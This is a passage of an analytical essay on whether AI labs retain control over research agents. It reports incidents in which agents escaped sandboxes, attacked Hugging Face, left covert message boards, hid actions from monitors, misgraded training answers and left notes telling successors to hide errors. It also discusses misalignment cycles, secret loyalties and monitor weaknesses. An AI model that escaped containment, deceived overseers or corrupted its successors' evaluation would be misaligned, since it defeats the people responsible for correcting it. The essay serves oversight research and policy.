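| Time until the public knew | 10 days | 14 weeks | Less than a week |

OpenAI failed to set the direction of the agents' work in all three cases, since the agents pursued things it hadn't asked for and would have forbidden. Refusing them access didn't help much either. Network controls blocked agents in the July tests and the September run, but both times the agents found another way out.

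In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also failed to correct what its agents had done. It removed the access it knew about, but not everything the agents had left behind or learned. After the repairs of early July, it resumed testing with a model that had trained while the first message board was in use. Agents running on this model then found a new way to leave messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to the package store using material earlier agents had left there.

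Ignorance explains most of the delay in July and nearly all of it in the Medicare case. By the time OpenAI knew what the agent had done in the Medicare case, being able to stop it was no longer useful. In September, OpenAI knew almost immediately but failed to stop the agent, partly for technical reasons and partly because staff weren't sure what to do. When responders made their decision on 27 June, they knew about the message board and could have stopped the run, but they misjudged how serious the situation was.

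More legal rights wouldn't have shortened any of these delays. OpenAI could have stopped its own tests at any time without asking a court or another company, and it stopped them within hours of understanding what they had led to.

### Incidents at other labs, and some that outsiders found

Outsiders also brought some of OpenAI's incidents to light. Earlier in 2026, its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Independent researchers who happened to study the wiki reconstructed the deleted pages. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The company then promised a framework for disclosing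 such behaviour.

OpenAI later confirmed that agents had used access keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. According to TechSpot, the research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had also tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time, and the department found no evidence that its site was affected.

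Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests that went back to April. The April date fits the delay of roughly three months in the letter from Rep. Casar's office. In October, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website like the one involving OpenAI.

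There is much less evidence about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on a small Ukrainian news site, says that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's tests had started going wrong in April. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) adds that agents from Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also broke out of containment. OpenAI has the most known incidents, but this may partly reflect how much it has searched for them and published what it found, so the counts are not a sound basis for ranking the labs.

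Pistillo and colleagues describe the year's incidents as the first real-world cases of bounded loss of control. They say that all of the incidents began in internal deployment and that all the leading AI companies were involved. The description fits if incidents are classified by whether people could still contain the agents. Judged by damage, however, most look more like deviations, because none of the accounts above describes losses anywhere near Apollo Research's upper limit for a deviation.

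### Were the tests to blame?

Some of the people closest to these events blame the tests more than the agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. On this view, a lab that tells agents to hack, switches off their safeguards and leaves a gap in the sandbox should expect that they might hack the wrong target.

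During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an OpenAI model attacking a practice network used real accounts and services outside it. The institute considered this unsanctioned, but it hadn't told the agents what limits applied to their internet use. Clearer instructions might have prevented the problem. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within roughly an hour. This response shows that people can stop such agents fairly quickly when monitoring works and staff know what to do.

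Misconfiguration explains how agents were able to exceed their instructions better than it explains why they did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and many looked for ways to hide what they had done. Neither the Medicare agent, which was doing ordinary research, nor the agent in September, which had a search task, was instructed to hack anything. OpenAI itself classifies getting around restrictions as misalignment, and an agent can be misaligned in this sense without wanting power or wishing anyone harm.

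One of the outside investigators takes a much darker view of the attack than Carreira. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. The two views are partly compatible, because an agent that is only trying to pass a test can still do serious damage if it is capable and persistent enough. What more capable agents might do with the same opportunities is a separate question.

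The cybersecurity specialists whom Axios interviewed in August considered it nothing new for an agent to leave its test environment. They were surprised mainly that labs lacked the internal controls to detect it. This criticism is fair even if misconfiguration explains every incident. The labs designed the tests, chose the agents' permissions and decided what to monitor, so a badly configured test is itself a failure of effective control.

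Better tests would probably prevent some of these incidents, since impossible tasks led many of the agents to look for ways to cheat. A lab can remove unsolvable tasks from a benchmark, but not from research, because it doesn't know in advance which ideas will work. Research agents will therefore often have a goal they can't reach by any permitted means, as many of the agents in ExploitGym did.

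## How could misaligned agents gain effective control?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped the tests within hours of learning what had happened. A lab might lose control for much longer if misaligned agents helped to build its next model. The argument that this could happen has five steps:

- some agents have aims their developers did not intend;
- the lab's tests miss this;
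- the lab gives these agents permissions over training or evaluation;
- the agents use those permissions to influence the next model;
- the next model is more capable, so the lab gives it more permissions.

Pistillo and colleagues call the result a misalignment cycle, in which each generation of agents inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it and is more capable of harm than the last. The lab would still own every model and could delete any of them, but nobody there would see a reason to.

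The argument has five steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but there is now some evidence about every step.

### Where unintended aims come from

Training rewards behaviour, and a model can learn the rewarded behaviour for the wrong reason. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of a disease. A model can similarly learn to pursue whatever its grader (the software or model that scores its work) rewards. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification.

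A model protecting an aim other than approval has an obvious reason to care what its successors are like. A model that values only approval has less reason to care, although it might still tamper with training or tests if that improved its score. The incidents of 2026 mostly look like agents trying to raise a score or finish a task, so they are much better evidence of cheating than of long-term planning.

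Penalising cheating doesn't always stop it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. More encouragingly, Anthropic saw an improvement after the break-ins during its security tests, and thinks changes to its training environments were responsible.

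Safety training can have odd effects. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after the company's software reset its context (the text the agent was working from), but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

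Pistillo and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". It is therefore fairly safe to assume that some agents have unintended aims, but it is much less clear how lasting or ambitious those aims are.

### What the tests can miss

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, an experiment in which they deliberately trained a model, Hacker-Opus, to be misaligned. They therefore knew in advance what an accurate evaluation should find. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus from production models, the ones a lab puts to use.

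It isn't very surprising that a reward seeker can pass such tests, because it tries to satisfy the test's grader as it would any other. But this reduces how much a lab can learn from a pass. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is a reward seeker. If 95% of ordinary models pass a test and only 20% of reward seekers do, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If 95% of reward seekers also pass, it stays at 10%, however many questions the test contains.

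The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces a model like Hacker-Opus, since the researchers were trying to produce one. It also does not show that the same tests would miss other kinds of misalignment, such as a model that openly refuses instructions. A lab also has other evidence, including its training records and what its agents do at work. Hacker-Opus may even help labs check whether a new test works, because they already know the model is misaligned.

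Tests have also missed problems in models that nobody had made misaligned on purpose. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not find misalignment as severe as what its security incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help it catch the same problem if it recurs, but the company says finding the most concerning behaviour before release is still difficult.

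A model may also behave well only in the situations that its developers test. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to correct a misaligned model by training it on human feedback. Afterwards, the model seemed aligned in conversation but was still misaligned when programming. Research agents mostly program, so a lab that tested such a model only in conversation would give it permissions for the work in which it was misaligned.

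Pistillo and colleagues point out that models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse for similar reasons. He has a stake in the subject because he runs Apollo Research, which does such testing for labs, but Anthropic's admission is consistent with his warning.

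### Agents as insiders

An insider who wants to sabotage a lab's research already has access, while an outsider has to break in first. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations that use AI models in high-stakes settings to treat them as insider risks. The memo is mainly about government agencies and contractors with classified information, but its description of AI models as insider risks fits labs at least as well.

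By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. They also quote a warning in an Anthropic report that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on models for work that affects the integrity of evaluations. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a complaint from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs often lack safeguards on the models they use internally. The agents therefore seem to have much of the access that the argument depends on.

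Companies have long experience with disloyal employees, but copies of a model differ from employees because either all of them are misaligned or none are. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would sabotage the company. A company with 30,000 employees can expect about three saboteurs, who probably don't know each other and whose colleagues may well catch them. If 30,000 agents all run on one model with a one in 10,000 chance of being misaligned, the expected number of misaligned agents is also three, but the actual number will be either zero, which is almost certain, or 30,000. If the model is misaligned, requiring one agent to approve another's work provides little protection.

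The comparison is too simple. Labs use more than one model, and a model may be misaligned only in certain situations, so its copies may not all misbehave at the same time. Both points would make the agents a little more like a human workforce.

### From one model to the next

Pistillo and colleagues describe several ways misaligned agents could influence a successor. The agents could corrupt its training data or reward signal, slow down research that might have corrected it, or distort its evaluation so that the lab trusts it with too few safeguards. Agents that chose the direction of research could do this less conspicuously, for example by favouring designs that are harder to monitor or safety experiments that waste time. Because people also make poor research decisions, a poor decision by an agent is weak evidence of sabotage.

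Such behaviour has already appeared on a small scale. In the experiment that The Decoder describes, researchers asked the misaligned model to help write code for the safety study itself, and it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. In other case studies from mid-2026, models grading training answers knowingly gave the wrong grade when the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, left instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

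An aim that has become part of a model's weights is much harder to remove than a note, which a lab can delete once it finds it. None of these examples shows a model giving its successor a lasting aim. The Apollo researchers who are to work inside OpenAI will study whether models try to weaken the controls on their future versions, so there may soon be better evidence.

A misaligned agent may also find it difficult to pass on its aims to a successor. Labs can't yet reliably train a model to have the aims they choose, and the agent would have the same problem. It might instead produce a model that shared neither its aims nor the lab's, which would still leave the lab with a misaligned model. This uncertainty should reduce an agent's motive to interfere, at least if the agent recognises it.

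How long a cycle lasts depends heavily on the lab's tests. Suppose a misaligned model has an 80% chance of producing a misaligned successor, and the tests catch half of these successors. The misalignment then has a 40% chance of passing to each new generation, and only about a 6% chance of lasting three generations. If the agents also weaken the tests so that the tests catch just 5% of misaligned successors, the chance of lasting three generations rises to about 44%. Agents that can influence both the next model and its evaluation are therefore much more dangerous than agents that can influence only one of them.

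A cycle could begin before agents do all the research. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers systems that automate only part of it, as long as they are highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme. Scheming means acting covertly to pursue aims the developer doesn't share. The paper doesn't assume that these systems do everything perfectly or avoid detection. It lists ways a lab could lose control, but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

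### What METR found inside four labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the main outside investigation of whether agents could begin to act on such aims. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. During February and March, METR studied the models' capabilities, their alignment and the monitoring around them. These correspond roughly to means, motive and opportunity, all of which METR concluded agents plausibly had for a small rogue deployment.

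According to the summary in secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR reached this conclusion because agents were working autonomously, with broad permissions, on the research and infrastructure for the next generation of models, and the labs' monitoring had weaknesses that agents could exploit. The motive could be as simple as wanting more computing power, an example given by Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI and other global problems. He also says that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies, a stronger claim than METR's "plausibly". METR's conclusion is about what agents could have done, and it isn't evidence that any of them had started a rogue deployment.

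METR did not expect such a deployment to survive a serious investigation, because agents lacked the necessary judgement and reliability. Small differences in daily reliability compound over time. A group of agents with a 10% chance each day of making a revealing mistake would get through a month without one only 4% of the time, compared with 74% if the daily chance were 1%. METR warned that means, motive and opportunity for longer rogue deployments could all increase significantly within months, and it designed the assessment to be repeatable.

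The summer's incidents are broadly consistent with this, since OpenAI regained control once it investigated. But a group of agents that an investigation would stop may still operate for a long time if nobody starts one.

### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it.

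Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives misalignment risk a low rating. It argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing is very unlikely. If a model did have such severe, unknown misalignment, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating for this kind of misalignment therefore depends mostly on its being rare.

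Anthropic's report gives four reasons why hidden misalignment should be rare: the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the reasons are fairly independent. They may not be, because the company's confidence in its earlier models presumably also rests on alignment tests.

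Anthropic acknowledges some of these weaknesses. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may find errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly an outside check, because the assessment concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

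METR provided an outside check in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Reviewers who rely on a company's own report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't easily find facts that the company left out or never discovered.

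METR has disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. For a separate review in March of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and examined two drafts. METR's agreement in the autumn therefore carries some weight, especially on automated research, where it had much better access.

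Anthropic's assessment that the risk is "low" gives no probability and covers only current models. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic, because he is talking about much more capable systems. But a lab that repeats its assessment for each new model could find the risk low every time until its tests stop working, and it might not notice when they do.

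### Reasons to doubt the argument

Sceptics can point out that nobody has demonstrated a lasting hidden aim in a released model. *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment*, a forum post whose title refers to Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, adds that many alarming demonstrations depend on artificial situations. In one, a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, but the post suggests that it may have inferred from the setting that its users really wanted it to break the law and cover it up.

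The sceptics seem right that lasting hidden aims in released models remain hypothetical. The usual reply is that a scheming model would hide its aims, and Hacker-Opus shows that a misaligned model can pass the tests. This is a fair criticism of those tests, but it isn't evidence that released models are scheming. If both passing and failing a test counted as signs of scheming, no result could count against the theory.

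But a lab might lose control to agents that have no such aims. Christiano argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Similarly, agents scored on the next model's performance could corrupt its evaluation while caring only about their score.

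Another reason for doubt is that agents are bad at hiding. They leave long transcripts, and OpenAI's agents often wrote down exactly what they were trying to do. But this helps only if somebody is looking, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach of the Medicare portal. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. The known cases are also a biased sample, because any agents that hid well would be missing. We can't tell from these cases alone whether there are many such agents or none.

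Agents also depend on the lab's computers, so the lab could in principle switch them off. This may be the best reason to think a lab could still recover from a mistake today. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is less reassured. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI regained control, which it could not easily have done if the agents had been running on somebody else's computers.

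Misaligned agents might have no reason to leave the lab, because it has the computing power, data, staff and funding to build a more capable successor. The agents would depend more on the lab's continued trust than on access to any particular machine. As long as they kept that trust, the people in charge of the off switch would have no reason to use it, even though it still worked.

### When legal control still helps

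Legal control is very useful to a lab that has discovered a misaligned model and still has it on its own computers. The lab can revoke the agents' permissions and retrain, replace or delete the model without asking a court. It can also go through all the agents' records and rerun their work. An employer who suspects an employee of sabotage has far fewer options, because employees have rights that agents lack.

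Repairing the damage is harder if the misalignment has already spread to later models. A lab that trains a new model every two months and learns of the problem after a year may have to discard six generations of models. It would also need to know which earlier model it could trust, and it may not be able to find out using the tests that missed the problem the first time. Retraining the latest model would be easier, but the model could still be misaligned in its work while appearing aligned in conversation, as in Anthropic's earlier experiment. If the lab relies on the same agents for most of its engineering, it would also have to find someone else to do the repairs.

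Legal control helps much less once copies of an agent are running on other people's computers. The lab can ask the computers' owner to delete the copies, and may be able to get a court order under its trade secret rights if the owner refuses. But if the copies were on hacked machines in several countries, the owners might not know the copies were there. The lab would have to find each machine before it could ask the owner to delete them, and the copies could keep moving to other machines in the meantime.

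## How could insiders, rivals or governments weaken a lab's control?

A lab can't control a copy of an agent on somebody else's computer. It can also lose control of agents that stay on its own computers and follow every instruction, because a lab is made up of a board, officers, staff and owners who can disagree. Suppose a board cancels a project, but the chief executive tells a group of agents to continue it and leave it out of their reports. If the agents obey, the board, which has the power to dismiss him, won't know it has a reason to.

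### Agents that secretly serve one person

The chief executive in this example gives the orders himself, so a record of them might expose him. He would leave less evidence if somebody had trained the model to favour him without being ordered to. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, called the principal, could be an executive, another powerful person or a foreign state. The paper's online summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. Developers who gave the model its loyalty might therefore call it aligned when their colleagues would not.

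A model with a narrow loyalty might, for example, insert one particular weakness into code when it receives a certain signal. A broadly loyal model would look for ways to help its principal in every task, and choose the means itself. Lamerton and Roger have trained narrow loyalties into small, freely available models. Auditors who could only study the models' behaviour failed to tell them from ordinary ones, and questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what the loyalty was. It is still unclear whether current methods could produce a broad loyalty.

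The closest public example in a released model is Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, people noticed that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a released model can defer to one person without any notice to its users, though if xAI's account is right, this behaviour wasn't a secret loyalty in the sense above.

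Secret loyalties would be much more dangerous in research agents. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data* argues that they could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then tamper with development to pass its loyalty on to later models. This resembles the misalignment cycle, except that a person inside the lab might be helping. Creating a secret loyalty also requires people to be fairly good at giving models the aims they choose, as one of Kwon's co-authors acknowledges in the discussion of the summary. Better alignment techniques would therefore reduce the risk of agents with aims of their own, but could make it easier to build agents that serve the wrong person.

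Writers disagree about who is most likely to try this. *AI Integrity* (2026) puts nation-states first because they have the resources, strong motives and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, though they risk retaliation if caught. Forethought, a research organisation, worries more about lab leaders. A chief executive seems harder for a lab to guard against because he may be able to authorise his own access to the training process, while a state has to get into the lab first.

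According to Kwon and colleagues, defenders have one advantage because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Suppose a model acts on its loyalty in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks. Ten thousand random tests would have about a 10% chance of catching it. If it acts in one of every 100 tasks that affect the beneficiary's interests, 300 tests designed around that person would have about a 95% chance. But the testers have to suspect the right person, which may not happen if that person is the chief executive and approves the test plan. The model must also not recognise the tests.

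### Orders that nobody is there to refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, which Forethought published in 2025, is mainly about how a small group could seize a state. People trying to take power illegally have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but they would need far fewer if AI systems could do the same work. This reasoning also applies inside a lab. Suppose an improper order requires the help of 100 employees, each of whom has a 3% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all of them quietly comply is about 5%. If agents do most of the work and only five employees need to know, that chance rises to about 86%.

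The calculation assumes that employees decide independently. In practice they watch what their colleagues do, so a group of a hundred might comply more often than calculated. Agents might refuse too, if the lab has trained them to reject illegal orders or report them to the board. But copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply, and an executive who controls training could order a version that doesn't refuse, or use a helpful-only model if the lab already has one.

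Employees who might report an order also have to consider the consequences for themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about its models' designs to an outside researcher. The three had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation.

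The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Labs have good reason to protect their designs, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening. Auditors rely on conversations with staff, as METR did at Anthropic.

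An executive who replaced his staff with agents would also be taking a risk. One contributor to an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the agents turned out to have aims of their own, the executive would already have removed the people most likely to notice.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

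A board can also lose control when everybody knows its decision but too few people will go along with it. In 2023, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, the first author of *When AI Builds AI*, was one of the four directors behind the decision.

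Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no vote on the board. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because the company was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors left the board.

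The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, so the board was not trying to stop dangerous research. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the company, but its employees and Microsoft had much of the real authority.

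Agents could have either helped or hurt the board. If agents had been doing most of the research, the employees' threat to leave would have been weaker. But the board would still have needed people to run the agents. If Altman's supporters had held the accounts that could change the agents' instructions and permissions, the directors would have had to identify those accounts and take them over in one weekend. A few people with access to those accounts might have been able to resist the board without getting 700 employees to sign a letter.

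OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft kept about 27%. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a model's release.

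These are substantial rights, but the pressures that defeated the old board remain. Staff can still threaten to leave, and OpenAI still needs investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nearly all the Foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, so they were largely supervising themselves. A power to halt releases also does little to control agents that a lab uses only internally.

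### When stopping costs too much

Even if everyone at a lab agrees that it has the right to stop its agents, competition can give it a strong reason not to. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company with the best research agents improves fastest, and so pulls further ahead. A lab that expects this will believe that stopping its agents for a month would set it back by more than a month.

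Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, and ignoring a real one would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The lab's expected loss from continuing is $100 million. If pausing alone would cost it $500 million because rivals would gain ground, the lab does better to continue, even though the total expected loss is $1.1 billion. If its rivals also paused and its own cost of pausing fell to $80 million, the lab would pause out of self-interest, even though its legal right to stop had not changed.

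Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reflects this pressure. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One defense of the change is that a careful lab that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But the new condition removes the pledge when the race is close, which is when labs are most tempted to take risks.

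### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic described its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for doing tasks well.

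| Lab and month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
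| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's training pauses have ended. Before lifting the September pause, the company had agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This leaves open whether agents could find a more difficult route.

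The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Earlier events give some reason to want an outside check. OpenAI, by its account in *Path to Astra* (2026), strengthened its defences before restarting its largest run on 28 August, but the agent that questioned an outside chatbot got past them 23 days later.

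OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's milder explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement came out seven weeks after the news of the cancellation and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The replacement is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The cancellation didn't delay OpenAI for long, though the timing doesn't prove that it rushed. Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent a lab's own staff from using the model.

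The pauses are good evidence that labs can stop despite competition. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic paused some training even though it no longer promised to.

However, the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and they followed incidents that gave both companies an obvious reason to act. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued throughout the August pause. Other models also used most of the computing power freed by OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. A lab would lose far more if it stopped all its research agents for six months because of ambiguous evidence while a rival carried on.

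### Stolen weights and rented computers

If a thief copies a model's weights, the lab can still direct its own agents, but it can't switch off the thief's copies or change what they do. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The lab might not notice until much later. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

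If someone steals a copy of an agent's weights, the value of the lab's legal title depends on who has the copy. If a former employee has taken it to a rival in the same country, the lab can sue under its trade secret rights, and a court may order the rival to delete the weights and pay damages. The rival has reason to obey because its offices, bank accounts and managers are within the court's reach, but its engineers will still know what they have learned from the copy. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to obey, and the lab can't sue an anonymous thief.

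Theft can also weaken the lab's control over its own agents. A rival with a copy is a closer competitor, so the lab risks more by pausing. The thief can test the copy in private to look for inputs that mislead it, then try them on the lab's agents. A hostile state might prefer damaging the lab's work to stealing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists protection against covert sabotage and against overt sabotage by states as separate open questions. A lab would notice an attack on a data centre, but it might keep using agents that somebody had secretly altered.

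A cloud provider that rents computers to a lab has more power to stop the lab's agents than to direct them, because it doesn't normally write their instructions or choose their tasks. Apart from its contracts, it has a commercial reason not to interfere, since other customers might leave if it shut down a lab's work without good cause.

These restraints may be weaker if the cloud provider has other interests in the lab. In 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud provider and a major investor, and it was also offering OpenAI's staff jobs. The government could also send an order to the provider, which might comply even if the lab refused.

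### When a government steps in

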